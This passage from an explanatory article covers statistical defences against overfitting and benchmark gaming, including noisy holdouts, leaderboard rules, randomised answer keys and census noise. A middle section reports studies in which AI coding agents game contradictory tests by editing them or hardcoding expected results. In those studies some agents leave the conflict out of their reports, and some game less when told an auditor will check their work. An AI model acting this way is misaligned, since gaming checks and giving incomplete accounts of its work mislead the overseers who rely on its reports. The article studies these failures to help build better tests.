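2. It compares the gap between the two averages with a threshold, such as 0.04, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
4. If the gap is above the noisy threshold, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise and subtracts one from a budget.
5. Once the budget is zero, it stops answering.

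Suppose a model is right on 63% of the training records and 50% of the holdout records. The gap is well above 4 percentage points, so the analyst receives a figure near 50% and the budget falls by one. If the model scored 61% on the training records and 60% on the holdout, she would receive 61%. She could have computed that figure herself, so she learns only that the holdout score is close to it.

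The analyst therefore uses up the budget only when her training result is misleading. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the holdout size *N*, as long as the number with misleading training results grows more slowly than *N*². By contrast, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm that must answer every query accurately can handle more than about *N*² queries if each may depend on earlier answers.

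### Why noise limits what the answers reveal

In a holdout of 10,000 records, replacing one record changes an average by at most 0.0001. Suppose the algorithm adds noise from a Laplace (two-sided exponential) distribution with a scale of 0.01. Replacing the record then changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^(0.0001/0.01), or about 1.01, so someone who sees the answer can learn almost nothing about that record.

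This property is called differential privacy. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. The noise in the threshold protects the comparisons in the same way. For a complete run of Thresholdout with budget *B* and noise scale σ, ε is at most

2B / (σN)

With 10,000 records, a noise scale of 0.01 and a budget of 10, the differential privacy parameter is 0.2, so replacing one record changes the probability of any whole sequence of answers by at most 22%.

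Computer scientists developed differential privacy to protect the people in a dataset, but it also limits overfitting. An overfitted model does better on the holdout than on fresh records because the analyst's choices depended on the holdout records. Under differential privacy, replacing a holdout record with a fresh one hardly changes which model she ends up with, so the model cannot do much better on the first record than on the second. This holds whatever her motives and however she uses the answers she receives, because processing them cannot add information about the holdout.

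The noise also makes the answers less accurate. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues treat the total error as the sum of the error from the noise and the error from overfitting. Exact scores have no error from noise but give no protection against overfitting. An algorithm that gave the same answer to every query would leak nothing about the test data, but it would be useless.

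### A simulation with nothing to find, and one with a weak signal

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on simulated data, with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 columns of random numbers. In the first version, the columns had nothing to do with the yes/no label, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst kept the columns whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both the training and holdout data, then combined up to 500 of them into one model.

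With an ordinary holdout, the model with 500 columns appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both halves, averaged over 100 runs. A short calculation explains this figure. About 5% of the 10,000 irrelevant columns pass both checks, which is about 500. Because the analyst selected these columns partly on the holdout, their correlation with the holdout labels averages about 0.015. Each column alone barely raises the apparent accuracy, but 500 together raise it to 63%.

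With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout estimated the true accuracy to within about four percentage points. An irrelevant column's training and holdout correlations differ by more than 0.04 in only about one in 200 cases. For almost every column, the analyst therefore receives only the training value and learns too little about the holdout to fit her model to it. Her model still overfits the training data, where the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 70%, but she can now detect this using the holdout.

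In the second version, 20 of the columns were weakly related to the label. Dwork and colleagues plot the results without giving numbers, and report that the analyst still found a good model with Thresholdout and did not overfit the holdout. The design implies that a model using only those 20 columns would be right about 61% of the time, and that adding the 480 irrelevant ones would reduce this to 52%. An ordinary holdout would show about 65% for the larger model, so an honest analyst would choose the worse one. Thresholdout prevents this mistake, but the scores it reports may be off by four percentage points.

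The simulation used far less data than the proof requires. For a threshold of 0.04, 10,000 queries and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires more than seven million holdout records, even with a budget of one. The simulated analyst also followed a fixed routine and did not try to defeat the algorithm.

Another practical difficulty is that the user must set the number of queries and the budget in advance. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) describes an alternative that needs no fixed number of queries and has a proved guarantee with a holdout of 4,000 records.

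### Pass-or-fail answers without noise

A hacker who searches the training data will submit many overfitted proposals, and each uses up some of Thresholdout's budget. If several analysts share the holdout, he can exhaust the budget for all of them. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, point out that the budget would run out quickly in this kind of search, and propose a method that adds no noise and tells the analyst only whether a proposal passed.

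Testing proposals on the holdout works if the analyst stops after finding one or a few true explanations. Until a proposal passes, every answer is "no", so the analyst could have assumed those answers and written the same list of proposals without using the holdout. The probability that any of *k* false proposals passes is therefore at most *k* times the probability for one. If a proposal must match all 40 records in a holdout, even a million irrelevant columns together have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false pass.

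### Reporting only clear improvements

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes that a competition leaderboard report a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the previous best. With a margin of 0.01, a score between 0 and 1 can improve only about 100 times, so even an unlimited number of submissions reveals little about the test data. For *k* submissions and *N* test examples, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log *k*/*N*)^(1/3), whereas with exact scores it can grow with the square root of *k*.

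The original Ladder adds no noise, but adding noise improves its guarantee. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows that the error of a randomised version shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−0.4), where *N* is the number of records, compared with *N*^(−1/3) for the original. Halving the error therefore takes about 5.7 times as many records instead of eight times as many.

Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden yes/no labels. Kaggle's usual scoring greatly overstated the accuracy of a model that did no better than guessing on 8,000 other labels. The error of their own scoring method, the Ladder, stayed within what luck would produce if the attacker had submitted the same number of random guesses and kept the best one.

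A replay of 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle photo competition tested how much the Ladder harms honest entrants. The rankings hardly changed. In the final top ten, only the sixth and eighth entries swapped places. Most differences among the leaders were too small to be statistically significant, so hiding small improvements withheld little useful information from entrants. But there was little overfitting in this competition, so the replay doesn't show how much the Ladder would help.

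An entrant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee in which the number of records needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

In a small simulation, *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) compared several ways of reporting scores. Exact scores on a reused test led to overfitting beyond the permitted limit in all 20 runs. Three coarser methods (the Ladder, rounded scores and a single final score) reduced the overfitting to zero. Noisy scores, produced by scoring each submission on a fresh random subset, worked less well. They kept overfitting within the limit in every run, but it still averaged 84% of the limit.

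### Benchmarks that report several scores

Benchmarks for language models often cover several tasks, and users may care about some tasks more than others. This weakens the Ladder because many more submissions can be the best under some weighting of the tasks, and each new best score reveals information about the test.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it is proportional to the square root of the number of submissions. That is as large as if the owner had to answer every query accurately. The test size reaches this level when the number of criteria is only proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions. Announcing only the winner for each weighting does not avoid the problem.

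They also simulated attacks using archived results from four language-model benchmarks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other three. They tested two rules for revealing scores. Under the first, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a record. Under the second, the attacker saw its score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. A "false winner" is a submission that came first on the reused test but not on held-out questions. The table shows how often one occurred in 250 trials per benchmark.

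| Benchmark | False winners, overall score only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The attacker's final model never came first on the held-out questions. The high rates in the middle column show that reporting only records is not enough if the required margin is zero. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point cut false winners from 56.0% to 8.4% when the attacker saw only overall scores, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% when it saw task scores. Larger margins would also hide real improvements.

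Allouah and Duchi propose a Frontier Ladder, which records a new result only if it is clearly better under some weighting of the criteria, and adds noise to both the comparison and the recorded scores. For a small, fixed number of criteria, they prove that the required test size grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions. They leave open how often ordinary model development causes the overfitting that their attacks produced.

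### How much overfitting happens in practice

Without a deliberate attack, the distortion can be small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each of eight model designs per benchmark, they tried 30 combinations of settings and chose the best using either separate validation data or the test itself. They repeated this 30 times with different data splits.

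Tuning on the test raised average scores by 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points. In 35 of the 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every design was tuned this way, only two of the 40 overtook a rival, and the top design stayed the same on every benchmark. When only one design at a time was tuned this way, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. Tuning on the test therefore distorts a ranking mainly when only some entrants do it.

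Fregonara and colleagues chose the settings at random, without using earlier scores to decide what to try next. A more persistent search could inflate scores further, though some benchmarks are hard to overfit. Feldman and colleagues found that their best attack on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories, gained only about three percentage points from 5,000 queries. They attribute this partly to the number of categories, since ruling out one wrong category still leaves many that could be right.

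In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), AI research agents developed models for eight tasks. Some agents saw exact validation scores, while others learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far. The agents with less feedback did as well or slightly better on fresh data in all eight tasks, so honest searchers may lose little from very coarse feedback. On the five classification tasks, validation and fresh-data scores differed by at most 1.9 percentage points, within the theory's 95% bounds.

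Bertran and colleagues attribute the lack of overfitting to the fact that successful strategies can be described briefly. Another agent could usually match a model's performance using only the training data and a description of 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Relatively few descriptions are that short, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit thousands of test records by chance.

This explanation does not apply to datasets with few records and many columns, where baits are most useful. Naming one of 10,240 columns takes about 13 bits, but ten yes/no outcomes contain only 10 bits, so some irrelevant column will probably fit them all. With 5,000 records, by contrast, the bound that Bertran and colleagues use implies with 95% confidence that the best of those columns would look at most 3.6 percentage points better than it is.

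### How score noise differs from baits

Thresholdout applies the same rule to the hacker and to an informed proposer, and gives each a roughly accurate score for his proposal. Unlike baits, its noise does not work against the hacker in particular. His proposal fails because he fitted it to the training data, and it would also fail on an ordinary holdout. The only role of the noise is to keep the holdout reliable after many queries.

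*The Everlasting Database* (2018) proves that, under suitable conditions, a query that exceeds Thresholdout's threshold is almost certainly adaptive, meaning that the analyst chose it in response to earlier answers. Honest researchers also learn from earlier answers, so exceeding the threshold does not identify an analyst as a hacker.

Limiting the number of queries can separate informed proposers from hackers better than adding noise does. Suppose the owner in the small case publishes no data and gives each proposer two pass-or-fail tests on the ten secret records. The informed proposer tries both candidates and gets the true cause adopted more than 99.9% of the time, while the hacker passes only about once in 500 attempts. However, the owner would have to stop people from using several accounts, and researchers would have no data to explore.

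## Experiments with published tests whose answers were altered

An owner who wants researchers to have the data can publish a whole test with its answers, but choose or alter some of those answers at random. Anyone who relies on the published answers then reproduces the owner's random choices, which nobody could predict from knowledge alone. Most experiments of this kind concern language models, which developers train on text from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model may score well by recalling them, which researchers call contamination.

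### A ceiling on honest scores

Suppose every question in a test has two correct answers. A question might ask for a prime number between 20 and 30, for example, which could be 23 or 29. For each question the owner tosses a coin, publishes one of the two answers as the key, and gives a mark only for that answer. An entrant who knows the subject perfectly but has not seen the key will match it half the time, so he can expect at most 50%. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2025) propose tests of this kind in *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*

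With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a perfect entrant's score is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A score of 55% is more than three standard errors above the 50% ceiling, and a perfect entrant would reach it by luck about 0.09% of the time. An entrant who knows 90% of the answers would score 45% on average and reach 55% less than once in a billion attempts, so almost all the risk of a false accusation falls on the very best honest entrants.

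The owner sets that risk by choosing the score above which it accuses an entrant. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions. The last column is for an entrant who truly knows 80% of the answers and has also memorised part of the key.

| Cut-off | Perfect honest entrant accused | At least one of 100 such entrants accused | Share of the key memorised to reach the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 3.1% | 96% | 22% |
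| 54% | 0.6% | 46% | 23% |
| 55% | 0.09% | 8% | 25% |
| 56% | 0.008% | 0.8% | 27% |

Raising the cut-off from 53% to 56% makes false accusations almost 400 times rarer, while only slightly increasing how much of the key an entrant can memorise before he is likely to be caught. An owner with many entrants can also correct for their number. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), which tests models for contamination by a different method, used a standard procedure that limits the expected share of false accusations among all accusations to 5%.

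An entrant can memorise part of the key and still score below the ceiling. The entrant in the table could memorise a sixth of it and still expect no more than 50%, and one who knew nothing could memorise half.

### What the ceiling costs honest entrants

Two models that know 80% and 90% of the answers will score about 40% and 45% on such a test. If each model answers a separate sample of 1,000 questions, the gap between them shrinks from 6.3 standard errors to 2.3, because the difference in scores halves and the sampling error grows. The worse model would then come out ahead about 1% of the time, compared with practically never under an ordinary key. Restoring the gap to 6.3 standard errors would take about 7,800 questions per model.

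The owner can avoid most of this loss by randomising only some of the answers. If it randomises 100 of the 1,000 answers and ranks entrants on the other 900 questions, the gap between the two models is 6.0 standard errors. A perfect entrant then has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a cut-off of 66 matches on the 100 randomised questions. But the entrant who knows 80% of the answers would have to memorise about 43% of the key to reach that cut-off, compared with 25% when the owner randomises every answer and sets the cut-off at 55%.

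### Planted questions with random answers

In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which the altered answers are usually wrong. They added a trigger phrase, such as an appeal to trust one's intuition, to a group of multiple-choice questions, then marked one randomly chosen answer option as correct for the whole group. A model trained on the published test tends to pick that option whenever a question contains the phrase.

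To check a model, the owner finds its most frequent answer for each trigger and counts how many of these match the random draws. A model that has never seen the test matches each draw with probability 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of options. With *B* triggers, the probability that the owner falsely accuses it for having at least *t* matches is

P[Bin(B, 1/K) ≥ t]

With eight triggers and ten answer options, the chance of wrongly flagging a model that never trained on the test is 19% for a cut-off of two matches, 0.5% for four and about 1 in 1.4 million for seven. These figures hold whatever the model's answering habits, because the test's owner drew the answers independently of them.

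Cheng and colleagues tried this on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass on the altered test, in which a tenth of the questions were planted. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question, four of the contaminated models matched all eight draws and the fifth matched seven. None of the clean models matched more than one. On Big-Bench-Hard, with seven options, all five contaminated models matched all eight. A single trigger would have been poor evidence, because two of the five clean models matched by chance on MMLU-Pro when only one was used.

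The owner knows which questions it planted, so it can leave them out of the ranking, and honest entrants lose nothing. But the main experiments were easy in one respect, because the models' extra training consisted only of the test. A benchmark that leaks into a web-sized training set is a tiny part of it and may leave a fainter trace.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, came closer to that situation without altering any answers. They had a language model rephrase each question while favouring words from a secretly chosen half of its vocabulary, with the half changing from one position to the next. A model trained on the rephrased questions picks up a slight preference for the same words. They then trained one-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of web text, mixing in the rephrased benchmarks a varying number of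 times.

When contamination had raised a model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by five percentage points, the model's preference was so strong that an uncontaminated model would match it less than once in a thousand cases. Rephrasing hardly changed the scores of three existing models on ARC-Easy and left their order the same. On another benchmark, one model's score rose from 38% to 42%, but this also happened when the rephrased questions had no watermark. Watermarking therefore lowers honest entrants' scores less than a random key does. However, someone must run the suspect model on the questions and examine its word-by-word predictions, whereas the ceiling test needs only a score.

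### Tests that no correct solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. One version changed a single expected result, for example from 2 to 3, and the other added a check that contradicted an existing one. A program that follows the instructions must score zero, so any pass shows that the AI agent fitted its work to the test.

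The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told not to edit them, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tests with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory checks. OpenAI's o3 passed 49% of the contradictory tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the altered tests for self-contained programming puzzles. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also used other methods, such as writing code that detected the test and returned the expected result.

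The rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the puzzles with contradictory checks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's fell only to 33%. On the software repairs, letting the model hand a faulty task to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the instructions. Each model made 120 attempts under varying conditions.

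| Model | Gamed the test | Clearly explained the conflict when gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 |

The agents had to follow the written instructions, but Ozer and Nti also told them that the task would count as accepted once all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the instructions took priority over a contradictory test, no model gamed the test in 280 further attempts. Much of the gaming in the table therefore came from unclear priorities, though this doesn't explain why so many of Gemini's and GPT-5.6's reports omitted the conflict or described it vaguely.

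Passing a contradictory test proves that the work was fitted to the test, but not that the agent was dishonest. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests can prompt agents to make repairs and report them openly, as Kimi K3 usually did. They therefore use tasks that look possible and plant forbidden material, such as another candidate's answer. They then count deliberate attempts to use it. Among nine agents, the overall rate of cheating attempts ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 never gamed Ozer and Nti's tests, yet it tried to cheat in 62% of CheatBench's mathematical research tasks. Not gaming contradictory tests is weak evidence that an agent would not use a leaked answer key.

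Altered tests can also be faulty in ways their makers did not intend. When *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the software repairs from ImpossibleBench, it excluded 54 of the 348 tasks with a changed result and 66 of the 348 with contradictory checks, because the alteration had broken the test file. Some of these files did not compile. Zhong and colleagues had discarded altered tests that the original solution could pass, but no solution can pass a broken file, so their check did not remove these tasks. An agent's failure on such a task does not show whether it would have gamed a working test.

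Programs can become fitted to a test without anyone intending it. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics processors, keeping each new version that ran faster on a few measured settings. Of 53 programs that improved on those settings, 16 failed to improve on a setting the search had never measured. Several contained special code for the exact sizes in the measurements. In three tasks, the description accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and four winning programs included special code for that setting too. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the search, the code for the hidden setting no longer appeared.

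### Detecting contamination when nobody altered the answers

Most published benchmarks contain only true answers, so auditors have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. A common method is to give the model the first part of a question and check whether it can reproduce the rest. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this method is wrong, using seven open models and recent competition maths problems.

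When the models saw the first 80% of each problem, they reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases. The figure was 6.2% for problems from 2026, which were newer than every model. The matches on these newer problems were false alarms, which arose because the missing text was often a short, predictable request to find some quantity. There were no exact matches when the models saw only 40% or 60% of the problem, but a looser criterion based on similar wording still flagged 2.1% of cases at 60%.

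The method also seems to miss contamination. Earlier research found that a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could exactly complete 54.6% of the problems in a well-known mathematics benchmark. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek had built from it and found that, on at most 3.4% of the problems, it showed recall that other model families did not. The later training may have removed the verbatim memory but kept the advantage, though Anand does not treat this as proven.

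Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain why a clean result may mean very little. They cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct. In their analysis, the smallest share of seen questions that an audit can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of false accusation, is roughly

2.49 / (e · √m)

Here *m* is the number of questions and *e* is the difference between a model's average result on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. To detect contamination in half as large a share of the test, an audit needs four times as many questions. With 1,000 questions and an *e* of 0.2, it would usually miss contamination that affected less than 39% of the test.

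The same formula shows how informative a random key is. For an entrant who knows every answer, seeing the key raises his match rate from 50% to 100%, and the standard deviation is 50%, so *e* is 1. The owner can then detect contamination of about 8% of the questions. For the entrant who knows 80% of the answers, the owner can detect contamination of about 23%, because that entrant's honest score is well below the ceiling. The formula recommends too few questions when samples are small. In all nine of Shihab and colleagues' valid trials, tests with the recommended number of questions detected contamination between 1% and 74% of the time instead of 80%.

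An ordinary audit also needs comparable questions that the model has certainly not seen, and outsiders rarely have these for a commercial model. The owner of a randomised answer key doesn't need them, because the owner can calculate the risk of a false accusation from the coin tosses used to randomise the key.

However, the ceiling test detects only knowledge of the answer key. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five ways in which answers can reach a model. The model may have trained on the questions themselves, on their source documents, on later news of the outcome, or on many questions of the same pattern, or it may find the answers during the test. A model that has read the source documents may know every true answer, but it still can't predict the coin tosses, so its score can't rise above 50% and the owner would take it for an excellent honest entrant.

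### What changes when the owner punishes high scores

In the one-round game, the hacker does best to match every noisy entry. Once the owner punishes scores above the ceiling, the hacker does better with less than a perfect match, because the owner always rejects a score of 100%, which no honest entrant could achieve. Echenique and He assumed a perfect match when they calculated their noise levels, so those levels cannot be applied directly to a test with a ceiling.

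The ceiling limits a hacker's gain but doesn't eliminate it. If a hacker with no real knowledge scores below the cut-off, the owner can't distinguish his score from one based on knowledge. Testing on secret raw data is stronger in this respect, since noise lowers the hacker's chance of passing whatever he submits. Punishment also requires an owner with the power to exclude entrants or publish accusations. A benchmark's organiser may have that power, but Echenique and He's data owner does not.

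Some AI agents seem to game tests less when they expect their work to be checked. Ozer and Nti told the agents in half of the attempts that a human auditor would review every change to the files. Kimi K3 gamed the test in 57 of 60 attempts without this notice and in 26 of 60 with it. GPT-5.6's rate of gaming fell from 97% to 75%, while DeepSeek's, Qwen's and Gemini's barely changed. The effect was not statistically significant in the planned analysis, which did not include Kimi or Gemini.

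Cheng et al. and Sander et al. contaminated their models without trying to hide it. Their detection rates therefore apply to accidental contamination and careless copying, and would probably be lower against a hacker who expected the check. The limit on false accusations would still hold, because it depends only on the owner's random choices and on honest entrants not having seen them.

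## What real data releases show

Benchmark owners plant errors to catch copying. Statistical agencies have altered far larger datasets for decades, but mainly to protect the confidentiality of the people and businesses in them. Their releases were not designed to stop people from gaming a test, but they show how much deliberate noise hinders honest researchers and whether an agency can run a service that tests outsiders' findings on the original records.

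### How the US Census Bureau has added noise

The Census Bureau used the TopDown Algorithm for the 2020 Census. The algorithm adds a random number to each count of people by characteristics such as race and age, first for the whole country and then for smaller and smaller areas. It then adjusts the counts so that none is negative and the small areas add up to the large ones. The noise satisfies differential privacy, so the published counts reveal little about any one person. Echenique and He note that the method replaced suppression and swapping (exchanging details between similar households in different places).

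*Statistics of U.S. Businesses* uses a simpler method. The Census Bureau multiplies each establishment's figures by a random factor close to 1 before adding them up. If the factors are independent and each one raises or lowers the figures by 10%, a single shop's payroll is 10% wrong, but the total for 100 shops of similar size is typically wrong by only about 1%.

This averaging helps honest users, but it would also help a hacker. A pattern he finds in noisy totals will usually be in the accurate totals too, so few of his matches would be baits. Both products also lack a test on the raw data. They are therefore evidence about how much accuracy is lost to noise, not about how noise affects hackers.

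### What noise costs honest researchers, and how far they can correct for it

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods*, estimated the errors that TopDown introduces. The errors were generally no larger than other census errors and similar to those from swapping. They could still be substantial in places with few people, since an error of five people is a quarter of a group of 20.

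If the owner publishes the distribution of the noise, researchers can correct for some of the damage. In the yes/no data of Echenique and He's model, suppose a column matches the outcome in a share *f* of the raw records. After flips at noise level *q*, the average share of matches is

1/2 + (1 − 2q)(f − 1/2)

The noise multiplies the column's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2*q*. At 10% noise, a column that matches 95% of the time appears to match 86% of the time. A researcher who knows *q* can divide the remaining advantage, 36 percentage points, by 0.8 to recover the original 45.

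Dividing by 0.8 also magnifies the sampling error. For a weak relationship, the researcher needs about 1.6 times as many records to regain the lost precision at 10% noise, and four times as many at 25%. With numerical data and a single covariate, independent noise in the covariate similarly shrinks the estimated slope. It multiplies the slope by the covariate's variance divided by the sum of the covariate's variance and the noise variance. If the noise has half the covariate's standard deviation, the slope falls by a fifth.

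The correction is valid only for a column chosen without looking at the noisy data, so it doesn't help the hacker. A column that matches perfectly at 10% noise would have a "corrected" match rate of 112.5%, which is impossible. If it is one of the many irrelevant columns, its true match rate on the raw records is about 90%.

Correcting for the noise in the 2020 Census is harder, because TopDown's final adjustments made the data usable but left errors that no longer follow a simple published distribution. The Bureau has also released the noisy counts from before those adjustments, whose errors do follow one. But Kenny and colleagues found these counts too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial populations.

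### The 2026 ban

The Census Bureau can no longer add noise to new official statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June 2026, states that noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product". The order also applies to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Both agencies must protect confidentiality by coarsening, which means rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

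According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban covers swapping and synthetic data. It does not affect products that are already public, such as the 2020 Census. Some workforce statistics will keep their noise for now because the Bureau's agreements with the states that supply the data require it.

In August, the change led the Bureau to postpone the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, without setting a new date. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) reported on 1 September that the order had also disrupted planning for the 2030 Census. The Bureau had been researching noise for that census, but its page *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* is now marked as out of date. A new administration could revoke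 the ban before the census, as NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) points out.

The department's main argument, as its spokesperson told NPR, is that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" has undermined confidence in its statistics. The spokesperson did not respond when asked for examples. At a statisticians' conference in August, Bureau leaders said that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, write that these officials offered anecdotes but no robust research in support.

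In March 2021, Alabama sued to stop the noise, with support from 16 other states, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). A court refused to block the data, and Alabama dropped the case. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, brought another challenge in September 2025.

The ban may hurt honest users more than the noise did. The last redistricting data without noise date from 1980. Jarosz and colleagues note that those data had less detail on race, no figures for the voting-age population, and block-level counts only in some areas. John Abowd, who was the Bureau's chief scientist when it introduced the 2020 method, told NPR that coarsening would reduce the detail "drastically" and that most political mapmakers would probably find such data unusable. The Economic Innovation Group's *A new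 threat to economic data* makes the same point about job statistics, where noise allows the Bureau to publish figures by industry, place and type of worker.

The ban also weakens the practical case for baits, because new official US statistics will no longer include the privacy noise that could have protected against hackers too. Private data owners and agencies in other countries can still add noise.

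An ordinary holdout remains more feasible than a noisy one. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau still permits random subsampling because it leaves the underlying records intact. The Bureau could therefore release a random subset and test proposals on the rest, if it could protect the people in the subset by coarsening their records. In small datasets with independent records, withholding records also screens proposers better than adding noise does.

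### Synthetic data with tests on the confidential records

The existing practice closest to Echenique and He's scheme uses synthetic data. An agency replaces real values with random draws from a statistical model, researchers explore the synthetic records, and the agency then runs their final analysis on the confidential records.

The SIPP Synthetic Beta is the Census Bureau's main example. SIPP, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, asks households about their earnings and benefits. The Bureau linked the answers to tax and Social Security records, modelled how the variables relate to one another, and drew new values for every variable. The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* sets out the procedure:

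1. A researcher applies with a short description of the project and a list of variables. The Bureau checks only whether the file contains the data that the project needs.
2. The researcher downloads four synthetic versions of the data and develops the analysis on them.
3. When the code runs without errors, the researcher sends it to the Bureau with the synthetic results.
4. Bureau staff run the same code on the confidential file.
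5. They check that the output would not expose anyone, then email the approved results to the researcher.

The service is free. A simple request can take as little as seven business days, and the Bureau limits how much output it will validate for each project.

This resembles the one-round game, but the Bureau sends the result to the researcher, not a policymaker. There is no pass mark, and a researcher whose finding disappears can keep quiet about it. The Bureau strongly urges users not to publish unvalidated results, but the test would screen researchers only if journals required validation.

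The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database works in a similar way. It contains 21 million establishment records for 1976 to 2000, according to the Census Bureau. The Bureau released it in 2011 through a server at Cornell University, which also hosted the SIPP data at the time.

### How often findings held up

In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Stanley and Totty tested the SIPP Synthetic Beta by running typical economic analyses on the synthetic and the confidential data. They worked at the Census Bureau and had helped run the validation service. They compared the direction and statistical significance of 94 regression estimates between the two datasets.

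| Comparison with the confidential data | Estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 59 | 63% |
| Synthetic data missed a significant relationship | 31 | 33% |
| Synthetic data showed a relationship that was not significant in the confidential data | 2 | 2% |
| Both showed a significant relationship, in opposite directions | 2 | 2% |

The median error was 8% for simple statistics such as averages and medians, and 24% for estimates from regression models. Analyses that followed the same people over time did poorly, probably because the Bureau had modelled levels of earnings rather than changes from year to year.

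When Stanley and Totty merged outside data into the synthetic file, the two sets of results were almost unrelated. The Bureau's model had not included the outside variables, so it could not preserve their links to anything else. Random flips would do less damage here because each noisy record still belongs to a real person, and outside information about that person remains relevant.

Researchers can allow for the extra randomness by combining results from the four synthetic files. On average, this made the confidence intervals about twice as wide as those from the confidential data. But combining results cannot correct the bias that arises when the model leaves out a relationship, which is a disadvantage compared with noise of a known distribution.

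In only four of the 94 cases, the synthetic data showed a significant finding that the confidential data did not support. A hacker could still find many baits, because a hacker searches for whatever fits best, whereas Stanley and Totty chose analyses typical of economic research. In the small case with ten records, 10,240 columns and 10% noise, fewer than one column in 1,000 is a bait, but baits make up 65% of the columns that the hacker would consider submitting.

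The 33% is more worrying for honest researchers. In the game, the informed proposer submits the better of his two candidates even if neither fits well, but a real researcher who sees no effect in the synthetic data may abandon a correct idea and never request a test.

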